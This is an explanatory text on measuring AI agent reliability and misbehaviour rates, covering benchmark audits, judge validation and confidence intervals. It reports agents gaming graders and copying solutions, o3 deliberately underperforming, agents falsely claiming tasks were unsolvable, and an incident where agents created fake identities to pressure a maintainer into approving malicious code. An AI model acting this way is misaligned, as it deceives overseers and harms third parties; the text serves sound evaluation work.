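Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested whether agents' results changed when tasks were repeated, reworded or run in a changed computing environment. The current version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026; the preprint had 14. The models attempted 165 GAIA tasks and 26 tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent handles airline customers' requests. The researchers left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them.

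They ran every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it, and calculated 12 metrics:

| Property | Metrics | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, resources used | Compare the five runs of each task |
| Robustness | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions | Compare accuracy with and without each change |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | Ask the agent how confident it is, then compare with the outcome |
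| Safety | Compliance with rules, severity of violations | Have a language model check the transcripts |

Calibration measures whether an agent is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination measures whether it reports more confidence when it succeeds than when it fails. The Brier score combines the two.

Overall reliability, an average of the first three properties in the table, improved only slightly over the two years, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents tended to choose similar types of action from run to run but varied the order, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Calibration improved noticeably. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, so on GAIA the newer models estimated their overall success rate more accurately but were no better at predicting which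 answers were wrong.

The overall score rose slowly partly because most models already coped well with tool faults and changed formats, which left two of the three robustness metrics little room to improve. The low consistency of outcomes is stronger evidence of a problem, because it had plenty of room to improve. However, the study used only one harness per benchmark, and another might have given different results. The agents tested on GAIA also searched the live web, so some of the variation between their runs may have come from the websites.

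The outcome consistency score for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. It equals 1 if all runs agree and 0 if exactly half succeed. An agent that always fails therefore scores 1, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy. With only five runs, the score is also too high on average. A task with a 50% chance of success would average 0.2 instead of 0. Readers found a mistake in the calculation described in the preprint, so anyone who quotes these results should use the current version.

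Changing the wording of instructions had a larger effect than most technical faults. The researchers used GPT-4o to write five versions of each instruction, with the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments that real users might produce. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA, possibly because an airline agent in τ-bench has only a few valid actions, while an agent that misreads a GAIA research question may search for the wrong thing for many steps.

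Small models can be much more sensitive to prompt wording. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) audited 15 open-weight models with one to eight billion parameters, on five benchmarks with five prompt variants each. For ten of the models, they measured the effect of wording as the gap between each model's best and worst accuracy on four of the variants. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative, the gap was 8.4 points for Phi-4-mini and 50 points for the larger Mistral-7B. Model size did not reliably predict the gap on any of the benchmarks.

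Some of these gaps may be due more to the scoring than to the model. One DeepSeek model had a gap of 91.6 points on SST-2, so its worst accuracy was at most 8.4%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The scorer probably failed to recognise many of its answers. Karmakar and Chatterjee excluded the fifth variant because of a similar problem. On a science test, that variant asked models to reason before answering, but the scorer read only the first character of the reply. Apparent accuracy fell by 72% to 88%, and searching the same replies for the final answer recovered most of the loss.

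A reworded prompt must also keep the same meaning. In one example from Rabanser and colleagues, a customer says they will have "3 checked bags", but a paraphrase mentions only three bags in total. An agent that booked no checked luggage would fail the task despite following the new instructions reasonably well. The researchers did not use the setting that produced this paraphrase for their main results, but the example shows why a person should read each new version before the test.

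### Keep tuning tasks out of the reported result

Evaluators often try several prompts or settings before the final test to make sure the system understands the tasks. If they choose the version with the best score and publish that score, they also select for luck. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of passing each task, whatever the prompt. An evaluator who tries ten prompts once each on the same 50 tasks can expect the best prompt to score about 80%. On new tasks, that prompt would score about 70%.

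The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing the tasks into three sets with no overlap:

- An exploratory set of perhaps two to five tasks, for trying things by hand.
- A tuning set with 70% to 80% of the tasks, for choosing prompts and settings.
- An evaluation set with the remaining 20% to 30%, which the evaluator does not look at until the choices are final.

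These shares are only a starting point. With Agent K's 80 tasks, they would leave 16 to 24 for the published result, too few to estimate a rate precisely. An evaluator who needs only small adjustments can tune on fewer tasks, and one who uses the developer's recommended settings unchanged may not need a tuning set. Near-copies of a task belong in the same set, since a prompt tuned on one copy will probably do well on the others.

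### How many repeats, and what to vary

The evaluator can plan the check before the main test and finish it before drafting the conclusion:

1. Write down what result would change the conclusion, such as a rate above a set limit or a different order between two agents.
2. Try a few tasks to catch faults in the tools and the scoring, and keep these runs out of the results.
3. Use as many different tasks as the budget allows, with at least two runs of each. Five runs, as in the Princeton study, are a reasonable minimum for a claim about consistency. To publish a value of ρ, the evaluator may need 8 to 16 runs per task, or 32 or more for complex reasoning, according to Mustahsan and colleagues.
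4. On a subset of tasks, change one thing at a time. Try at least two new wordings, then repeat the original wording on another day or server.
5. Calculate the uncertainty by task. One method is to draw tasks at random with replacement, keep all the runs of each task together, recalculate the score, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the scores gives the margin. To compare two agents, use the same draws for both. The method works poorly when only one or two tasks contain the event, as with Agent K's runs without internet access.

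If the conclusion changes between repeats, the evaluator needs more data or a weaker claim. Two agents that swap places between repeats are too close to rank. If the conclusion depends on the wording, the report should give the result for each version, and a safety claim has to hold for the version with the worst result. If the conclusion depends on the day or the server, the evaluator should look for the cause in the logs before combining the runs. Publishing only the results that support the original draft is unacceptable in all of these cases.

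Small evaluators may not be able to afford five runs of every task, and the International Network says it is still an open question what they should prioritise. With 80 tasks and a budget of 300 runs, one reasonable plan is to run every task twice (160 runs), run 20 randomly chosen tasks three more times each (60 runs), and run those same 20 tasks twice in each of two new wordings (80 runs). If ρ is 0.5, the first 160 runs give as much information as about 107 independent runs, or 80% of what Agent K's 400 runs provide. The headline rate should come from those 160 runs alone, so that the 20 tasks with extra runs do not count for more than the others.

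For Agent K, the easiest useful addition would be 20 more runs of the one task that produced both flagged runs without internet access. If the agent often breaks the rules on that task, its developer has a specific fault to investigate. These runs must stay out of the headline rate because the evaluator would have chosen the task for its bad results.

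## Did the scoring record what the system did?

Agent K's rate could be the same in every repeat and still be wrong. A task or its answer key may be broken, the system may have passed without doing the task, the scoring may have counted a refusal or crash as inability, or the judge may have misread the transcript. Some of these faults raise a score and others lower it, and we have no reason to expect them to cancel out.

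### Broken tasks and wrong answer keys

Kirgis and colleagues checked the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench for faults. They started with tasks that nearly every agent failed and tasks that more capable agents failed relatively often, since the answer key may mark a strong agent's correct answer as wrong. They used two language models to compare transcripts of failed runs with the airline's policy and the answer key, then checked every task themselves.

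A review found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had answer keys that contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. For example, one tool that should have upgraded a passenger's cabin changed only the price. Without the 25 faulty tasks, the average pass^5 of 13 agents (the share of tasks an agent passes on all five attempts) rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Some rise was inevitable, because a review that starts from failures mostly removes tasks that agents fail. Still, the two averages imply a pass^5 of only about 1.6% on the faulty tasks, which were close to impossible as scored.

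Faulty scoring can also reward an agent that does nothing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returned only empty responses on the same airline tasks. It passed 38% of them, more than an agent based on GPT-4o did. Some customers ask for things the policy forbids, and the scoring counted an empty response as a correct refusal.

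Zhu and colleagues turned such cases into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. One part covers task validity, meaning that a system can succeed if and only if it has the skill being tested. Another covers outcome validity, meaning that a passing score shows the system completed the task. They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found flaws of each kind in seven. An agent could score 100% on one of them, SWE-Lancer, without completing any task. KernelBench, which tests whether agents can write fast code for graphics chips, overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because its tests covered too few kinds of input.

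Several items on the checklist are also useful just before publication:

| Check | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Clear all files and data between tasks | Something left over from one task helps or hinders the next |
| Keep the answers out of the agent's reach | A high score may come from copying |
| Freeze the environment | A website changes and the answer key becomes outdated |
| Detect interruptions in outside services | An outage looks like inability |
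| Write a program that solves each task | Nobody notices that a task is impossible |
| Accept every equivalent form of the answer | Correct answers fail because of their wording |
| Try guessing, or listing every possible answer | An agent can pass without knowing anything |
| Inspect surprising results | Easy tasks that always fail may be broken, and hard ones that always pass may have a shortcut |

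A program that solves each task should score 100%. An agent that does nothing should score close to zero, unless doing nothing is the right response to some tasks. Both tests take little effort, and an unexpected result from either is a reason to delay publication.

### The audits of SWE-bench and FrontierMath

Tasks can still be faulty after experts have reviewed them. Three software engineers independently reviewed every problem considered for SWE-bench Verified before its release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because the model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

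A model could fix the reported bug correctly and still fail the tests. In 49 of these problems, the tests required details the description never mentioned, such as a particular name for a new function. In another 26, they checked for features the description left out, and the other seven had various faults.

The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. That is a minimum, because the audit did not cover the other 362 problems. It was also unlikely to find the opposite fault, tests that accept wrong solutions, because it covered only problems that o3 often failed. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research that found this fault in 5.2% of the benchmark's tasks.

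Successes on broken tasks also need checking. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the model's reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the task description omitted, and linked that parameter to a particular version of the software. The model had apparently learned this from release notes in its training data.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 to be broken (27.4% of the public set). A separate review of the same 286 tasks, with five engineers per task, found 249 broken (34.1%).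 OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the totals exclude any broken tasks it missed.

The two reviews differed most over tests too weak to catch incomplete solutions. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the public tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Removing only the impossible tasks would therefore leave some that are too easy to pass.

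FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, had an even larger gap between reviews. When Epoch AI reviewed a random sample of the problems a second time, it found errors in about one in 20. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, released with the corrected set in June, reports errors in 42%. Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. The first sample was random, so its error rate was most likely low because the reviewers missed mistakes in very difficult mathematics.

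The error rates from these audits refer to different groups of tasks, and it is easy to quote them wrongly:

| Benchmark | Published error rate | What the rate refers to | Known faulty share of the full set |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| τ-bench airline | 50% | All 50 tasks | 50% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 59.4% | 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently | At least 16.4% of 500 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 27.4% or 34.1% | 731 public tasks, of which reviewers examined 286 | The same, as a minimum |
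| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | 42% for all tiers | 300 problems in these tiers | 43% |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | 42% for all tiers | 50 problems in this tier | 38% |

A benchmark with many errors may still rank models in roughly the right order. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Digital Applied, relays Epoch's statement that scores rose on the corrected set while the rankings stayed similar. The old scores were still inaccurate measures of how many problems a model could solve.

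Evaluators who use an existing benchmark should look for corrections to it, state which version they used, and recalculate the score without the tasks known to be faulty. They must remove the same tasks for every system, and should report the scores with and without those tasks.

### Passing without doing the task

A system can also exploit a sound task in a way the task's designer did not foresee. Hamin and Edelman of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) define evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator built it. The definition concerns the score's validity, so an evaluator can apply it without deciding whether the system intended to deceive.

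They distinguish solution contamination, in which the system obtains information that gives away the answer, from grader gaming, in which it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the task as intended. They searched CAISI's past transcripts with an AI tool and estimated how often a run had succeeded by cheating:

| Benchmark | Type of cheating | Share of transcripts, at least |
|---|---|---:|
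| Cybench (security challenges) | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench (known software vulnerabilities) | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

These figures are lower bounds, since the search may have missed cases. Even a small share of all runs can be a large share of the successes. If an agent passed 10% of its runs, including 4.8% of all runs that it passed by cheating, nearly half of its successes would be false.

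Reported figures are much higher for some newer systems. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models had copied solutions from the projects' own histories. According to Hyrax (2026), a company blog, the coding company Cursor found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful runs on the benchmark had retrieved the fix. When Cursor blocked this, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The blog is a second-hand source, but if its figures are right, the model could solve most of those tasks without copying. Closing the loophole and repeating the runs therefore gives a better estimate of ability than counting every suspect success as a failure.

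Reviewers need the full instructions to decide whether an agent cheated. If the task allowed web searches and did not exclude published solutions, an agent that used one may have broken no rule, even though its score no longer measures the intended skill. Hamin and Edelman recommend stating in the prompt what is allowed and agreeing on common rules for each benchmark, so that different evaluators' results are comparable.

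Kirgis and colleagues advise comparing how often a behaviour occurs in successful and failed runs. Failed attempts to cheat do not inflate a capability score, but they may matter when reporting the system's propensities. The report should explain how its totals count runs that succeeded by cheating.

### Refusals and crashes counted as inability

In many evaluations, a run that ends without an answer scores zero, whatever the cause. Kirgis and colleagues cite studies in which errors in using tools accounted for half or more of the failures. In one security evaluation, installing missing software packages raised performance by 10%. Some failures may be deliberate. In tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, the model o3 reasoned that it should answer science questions wrongly because a high score would be penalised.

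Technical failures are often easy to find because they leave standard messages such as "command not found" or "permission denied". Refusals have no standard wording, so Dubois and colleagues, from UK AISI, CAISI and other organisations, used a language model to find them. It sorted transcripts into four groups: the agent tried earnestly, refused at first but made progress, avoided the task without saying so, or refused throughout. While checking the model's labels, the researchers noticed that some agents had given up and claimed that the challenge was unsolvable or the environment faulty, so they widened the third group to include these runs.

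The evaluator should decide how to treat each cause of failure before seeing its effect on the score. If the harness crashed, it is best to fix the harness and repeat the run. In a capability evaluation, the report should give refusals separately, because the agent might have succeeded if it had tried. An agent that ran out of tokens failed within that budget, but it might succeed with a larger one.

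Successes need to be checked as carefully as failures. People tend to investigate a disappointing score, and if they repeat only the failed runs, their corrections can raise the score but not lower it.

### Which transcripts to read

Reading every transcript is rarely practical, so reviewers need a sample that can reveal both false alarms and missed cases. They should read:

- Every flagged run, or a random sample if there are too many.
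- A random sample of unflagged runs from each cohort, because otherwise nobody will find what the judge missed.
- Anomalies, such as successes in very few steps, runs that stopped near a limit, tasks with very different results between runs, and agents that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones.

Dubois and colleagues recommend reading some transcripts in full and only the beginning and end of others, to cover more runs. They also suggest sampling transcripts of different lengths. Anomalous transcripts are good for finding faults, but they can't be used to estimate how common a fault is, because the reviewer picked them for being unusual.

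A reviewer can easily read all ten of Agent K's flagged runs but needs to sample the other 490 scored runs, and a small sample can miss many cases. If the reviewer reads 60 at random and finds no unauthorised action, as many as 5% of the unflagged runs could still contain one. That would be more than 20 missed cases, over twice the number of flagged runs. In general, if a reviewer finds no unauthorised action in n randomly chosen runs, the upper limit on the share of runs containing one is about 3/n, with 95% confidence. To get that limit down to 1%, the reviewer would have to read about 300 runs.

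A better plan might be to read all 92 unflagged runs with internet access, where the agent had more opportunity to do harm, and a random 100 of the 398 without it. The 60 runs that hit the time limit also have transcripts, and an agent can take an unauthorised action before time runs out.

### Checking the judge against people

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to compare automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample of transcripts. The human labellers need a written definition of the behaviour, and they should label the transcripts without seeing the automated judge's answers. The sample should exclude transcripts that the evaluator used to improve the judge's instructions. If the behaviour is debatable, at least two people should label each transcript, and the report should include how often they disagreed.

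The comparison gives two error measures. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of runs without the behaviour that the judge does not flag. An overall agreement rate can hide poor sensitivity. If an agent breaks a rule in 2% of runs, a judge that never flags anything agrees with the human labels 98% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring agreement beyond chance:

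κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement to expect if the judge and the person assigned labels independently but used each label as often as they did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The judge that never flags anything has a kappa of 0.

The τ-bench study provides a real example. Kirgis and colleagues published how often each language model agreed with their own labels of the 50 tasks, and these measures follow from their counts:

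| Measure | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sensitivity: faulty tasks flagged | 23 of 25 (92%) | 24 of 25 (96%) |
| Specificity: sound tasks not flagged | 13 of 25 (52%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |
| Overall agreement | 72% | 80% |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.60 |

Both models found nearly all the faulty tasks but also flagged many sound ones. Their flags were useful for deciding what a person should read, but counting them would have greatly overstated the number of faults. Adding a second model would not have removed all the false flags, because both models flagged at least six of the same sound tasks.

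The human labels were not perfect either. A team at Amazon had reviewed the same tasks and agreed with Kirgis and colleagues on 41 of the 50, a kappa of 0.64. That is only slightly better than Claude Sonnet 4.5's result. The researchers had also seen the models' flags before deciding, which may have increased the agreement.

Judges can do much better on clearer questions. Dubois and colleagues report that their refusal classifier chose the correct label from four options in 99.0% of 400 samples. However, one researcher supplied all the human labels. The paper also names GPT-5 as the classifier in one sentence and Claude Sonnet 4 in the next, so readers can't tell which model achieved the result. This matters because a new model or prompt needs its own validation.

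Dubois and colleagues found that a judge sometimes continued the agent's task instead of grading the transcript, so the judge's prompt has to mark clearly where the transcript begins and ends. Judges may also report things that are not in the transcript. Asking the judge to quote the exact passage that supports each label reduces this problem and makes the label quicker to check.

When reviewers read every flagged run but only a sample of the unflagged ones, the sensitivity estimate has to account for missed cases in the runs they didn't read. Suppose they read all ten of Agent K's flagged runs and a random 100 of the 490 unflagged ones. They confirm seven flags and find one missed case. One missed case in 100 suggests about 4.9 in all 490, so the judge's estimated sensitivity is 7 / (7 + 4.9), or 59%. Counting only the one missed case they found would give 7 / 8, or 88%.

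### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

If the evaluator knows how often the judge errs, it is possible to estimate the true rate from the flagged rate. The judge flags some of the real cases and also raises some false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

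Epidemiologists use the same formula, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It works only if the judge is better than chance, meaning that its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1.

Suppose the judge for Agent K has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%. With internet access, it flagged eight of 100 runs, so the corrected rate is

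(0.08 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.79 = 8.9%

The judge probably missed slightly more cases than it falsely flagged. Without internet access, it flagged two of 400 runs (0.5%), and the formula gives −0.6%. A rate can't be negative, so the estimate is zero. A judge with 99% specificity would raise about four false alarms in 400 runs without any violations, so both flags may well be false. Since they come from the same task, something in that task may be triggering false flags. A person can determine whether they are false by reading the two transcripts.

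An estimate of zero does not show that Agent K never takes unauthorised actions when it has no internet access. The judge's error rates are also estimates from a limited sample. If the judge flagged 40 of 50 real violations and five of 500 runs without violations in that sample, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 67% to 89% for sensitivity and 97.7% to 99.6% for specificity. Across those ranges, the corrected rate with internet access could be anywhere from 6.6% to 11.4%, before allowing for chance variation in the eight flags.

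The evaluator can account for uncertainty in the flagged rate, the sensitivity and the specificity by drawing plausible values for each at random, calculating the corrected rate, and repeating this thousands of times. For Agent K with internet access, the middle 95% of the results would fall between roughly 3% and 17% if the runs were independent. The real range is wider because the eight flagged runs come from only four tasks.

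Finding 50 real violations may be difficult when Agent K has only ten flagged runs. The evaluator could use transcripts from other agents or write artificial ones, but these may be easier to judge than the real cases. The judge may also be less accurate on the runs with internet access if those runs are longer, so each cohort should ideally have its own error rates. If those rates are not available, publishing the uncorrected rate with the human review results is better than publishing a corrected figure based on guesses.

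## What is each rate divided by, and are all groups reported?

Once people have checked the judge's labels, the evaluator has a count of events. The published rate also depends on the denominator and which runs the evaluator excluded from it. The same records can produce very different rates, as an incident at UK AISI in July 2026 shows.

### Actions, runs and models

UK AISI gave agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters while comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to solve a security challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent created fake identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into approving malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

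Of the 122 runs, 10 (8.2%) had at least one unsanctioned action. There were 19 such actions across the 122 runs, an average of 0.16 per run. The percentage measures how often a run goes wrong, while the average measures how much unsanctioned activity to expect. Writing the average as a percentage would imply that 16% of runs went wrong, nearly twice the true share.

Seven models took part, but only two of them took unsanctioned actions. AISI gives the number of runs for both, and the other figures follow by subtraction:

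| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Actions | Actions per run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (20.9%) | 17 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (2.9%) | 2 | 0.06 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 122 | 10 (8.2%) | 19 | 0.16 |

Mythos 5's share of the actions, 17 of 19, means little without the run counts. If Mythos 5 had done 90% of the runs, it would have taken about 90% of the actions even if it behaved like every other model. It did 35% of the runs. The overall rate of 8.2% is correct for the test but far from the rate of either model that misbehaved.

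Runs are the most common denominator, but others suit some claims better:

| Denominator | Question it answers | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | How often does an attempt go wrong? | Long runs offer more chances than short ones |
| Tasks | On how many kinds of work can it go wrong? | The rate rises with the number of runs per task |
| Hours or steps | How often does it go wrong for the work done? | One long, bad run can dominate the total |
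| Runs in which the behaviour was possible | How often does the system do it when it can? | The evaluator has to decide what was possible |
| Successful runs | How many of the successes are false? | Readers may take it for a share of all runs |

The last mistake is easy to make with a figure from Cursor, which reported that Claude Opus 4.8 had copied the fix in 63% of its successful runs. That is about 55% of all its runs.

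### The interval around a rate

A rate based on few events needs an interval. The Wilson interval works well for small samples and rare events. For k events in n independent runs, with p = k/n, its two ends are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 8 events in 100 runs, it gives 4.1% to 15.0%. The interval extends further above 8% than below it, because a rate cannot fall below zero.

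Many textbooks give a simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), which fails when events are rare. For Agent K's two flagged runs in 400, it gives an interval of −0.2% to 1.2%, but a rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval is 0.1% to 1.8%.

For the runs at UK AISI, the Wilson intervals are 11% to 35% for Mythos 5 and 0.5% to 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. They overlap slightly, which people often take to mean that there is no clear difference. It is better to calculate an interval for the difference itself. If the higher rate p₁ has the interval l₁ to u₁, and the lower rate p₂ has the interval l₂ to u₂, the difference d = p₁ − p₂ has the limits

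d − √((p₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p₂)²) and d + √((u₁ − p₁)² + (p₂ − l₂)²)

The two models' rates differ by 18 percentage points, with an interval of about 3 to 33 points. Taken at face value, this result suggests Mythos 5 was more likely to take unsanctioned actions in this test, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

All these intervals assume that the runs were independent, but they were not. One agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents used them. Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single sustained line of activity. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt also led the agent to wrongly believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. The true uncertainty is therefore larger than the intervals show, and two ranges are too few to represent cyber tasks in general. AISI warns that it cannot yet estimate how likely the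 behaviour is in other settings.

If the only problem is repeated runs of the same task, the evaluator can divide the number of runs by the design effect before calculating the interval. If agents can affect each other's runs, no formula can fully correct for the dependence, so it is safer to publish the counts and describe how the runs are connected.

### What zero events can show

An evaluation in which nothing happened still leaves room for a real risk. Suppose the true rate is p and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no events in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that would still give at least a 5% chance of seeing none is

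p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, the same 3/n limit that applies to a sample of unflagged transcripts. With no events in 300 runs, the rate could be as high as 1%. A company that ran the agent 10,000 times a day could then have up to 100 incidents a day, even though the evaluation found none. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without an event.

Medical researchers have long used the rule for side effects that did not appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30, and asks of any report of zero events how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. The same questions apply to AI evaluations. If the judge catches only 60% of real cases, the limit after 300 runs without a flag is about 1.7% instead of 1%. If the 300 runs are five attempts at each of 60 tasks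 and the intraclass correlation is 0.5, they count as about 100 independent runs, and the limit rises from 1% to 3%.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also applies to subgroups. An evaluator who divides 300 clean runs equally among six tools has 50 per tool, so the limit for each tool is 6%.

The five models with no unsanctioned actions at UK AISI had 44 runs in total, which puts an upper limit of about 7% on the group's rate. But each model averaged fewer than nine runs, and for nine runs the exact formula gives a limit of 28%. A model that tends to misbehave in a quarter of runs could therefore have shown no unsanctioned actions in this test. The table above is not evidence that these five models are safer than GPT-5.6 Sol.

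### What Agent K's 2% combines

The draft about Agent K gives one rate, 2%, for two very different cohorts. The records support all of these figures:

| Denominator | Without internet access | With internet access | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Scored runs | 2 of 400 (0.5%) | 8 of 100 (8%) | 10 of 500 (2%) |
| Tasks | 1 of 80 (1.3%) | 4 of 32 (12.5%) | 5 of 112 (4.5%) |
| Runs started, if no dropped run contained a violation | 2 of 400 (0.5%) | 8 of 160 (5%) | 10 of 560 (1.8%) |
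| Runs started, if every dropped run contained one | 2 of 400 (0.5%) | 68 of 160 (42.5%) | 70 of 560 (12.5%) |

The 2% comes from the first row, and it depends on how many runs the evaluator did in each condition. Four-fifths of the scored runs had no internet access, so the low rate counts four times as much as the high one. If the evaluator had done 1,600 runs without internet access instead of 400, at the same 0.5% rate, the overall figure would have fallen to 0.9% even though the agent was no safer.

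Adding a confidence interval to the overall rate does not help, because the Wilson interval for 10 of 500 is 1.1% to 3.6%, which excludes both the 8% rate with internet access and the 0.5% rate without it. An overall rate makes sense only if the mix of runs matches the mix of real use. If customers use Agent K with internet access nine times out of ten, the expected rate is 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 0.5%, or about 7.3%. If nobody knows how customers will use it, the evaluator should publish the two rates separately.

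The interval for the 8% rate with internet access is about 4% to 15% if the runs were independent. They probably weren't, because all eight flagged runs came from four tasks. With about three scored runs per task, an intraclass correlation of 0.5 would widen the interval to roughly 3% to 19%.

The cohorts used different tasks, and the 32 tasks with internet access may have had more opportunities to break a rule. The difference between the cohorts therefore does not show that internet access causes unauthorised actions. The evaluator could test whether access has an effect by running the same tasks with and without it, if the agent can do them offline.

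In the rate by task, a task counts if any of its runs contains a flag, so tasks with more scored runs have more chances to count. The 100 scored runs with internet access could have come from as few as 20 of the 32 tasks, if the time limit removed every run of the other 12. The rate would then be 4 of 20, or 20%.

### From runs planned to runs scored

The draft omits the 60 runs that hit the time limit. They make up 37.5% of the runs with internet access, and depending on what happened in them, that cohort's rate could be anywhere from 5% to 42.5% of runs started. Neither extreme is likely, but the evaluator has no basis for assuming that the dropped runs resemble the scored ones. An agent that runs out of time may have been stuck, and a stuck agent may be more likely to try a forbidden route.

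Medical trials have the same problem when patients leave early. The *CONSORT 2025 statement*, a 30-item checklist for reports of randomised trials, includes a diagram that follows participants through each stage. One item requires three numbers for each group: how many people were assigned to it, how many received the intended treatment, and how many were analysed for the main outcome. These numbers are needed because, according to the *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, people who drop out of the analysis after assignment are unlikely to be representative of everyone in the study.

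An evaluator can do the same with a table. For Agent K, with five planned runs per task, it would be:

| Stage | Without internet access | With internet access |
|---|---:|---:|
| Runs planned | 400 | 160 |
| Runs started | 400 | 160 |
| Excluded because they reached the time limit | 0 | 60 |
| Excluded for any other reason | 0 | 0 |
| Runs scored | 400 | 100 |
| Runs flagged | 2 | 8 |

Each reason for exclusion needs its own row. Common reasons are a crash in the harness, a faulty task, a refusal and suspected cheating. If the evaluator repeated a run after a crash, the table should show the crashed run as excluded and the new one as started. Trial runs used for choosing prompts belong outside the table, but the report should mention them. In every column, the runs started minus the exclusions should equal the runs scored. If they don't, some runs are missing from the records.

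The table shows how many runs are missing but not what happened in them. For Agent K, the evaluator can find out by reading the 60 transcripts. If, for example, 15 of them contained an unauthorised action before time ran out, the rate of unauthorised actions within the time limit would be 23 of 160 runs, or 14.4%. The evaluator could also repeat the 60 runs with a longer limit, but must then give the other runs the same limit so that tasks with slow runs don't get more time than the rest.

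If nobody can recover the missing results, the report should give the lowest and highest possible rates. A conclusion that holds at both is safe to publish. It is therefore safe to publish the claim that Agent K breaks rules more often with internet access on these tasks, since even the lowest rate, 5%, is ten times the rate without access. The claim that it breaks rules in fewer than one run in ten with access isn't safe to publish, because it is false at the highest rate.

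### Three results from the same runs

The treatment of excluded runs can matter more than everything else in an analysis. METR (2026) measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of software task, in working time for a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated in more of its runs than any public model METR had tested on the same harness. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the result in three ways:

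| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in all three. METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure. This gives a cautious figure for what the model achieved under the rules but may underestimate its ability. Counting the cheating runs as successes credits the model with work it did not do.

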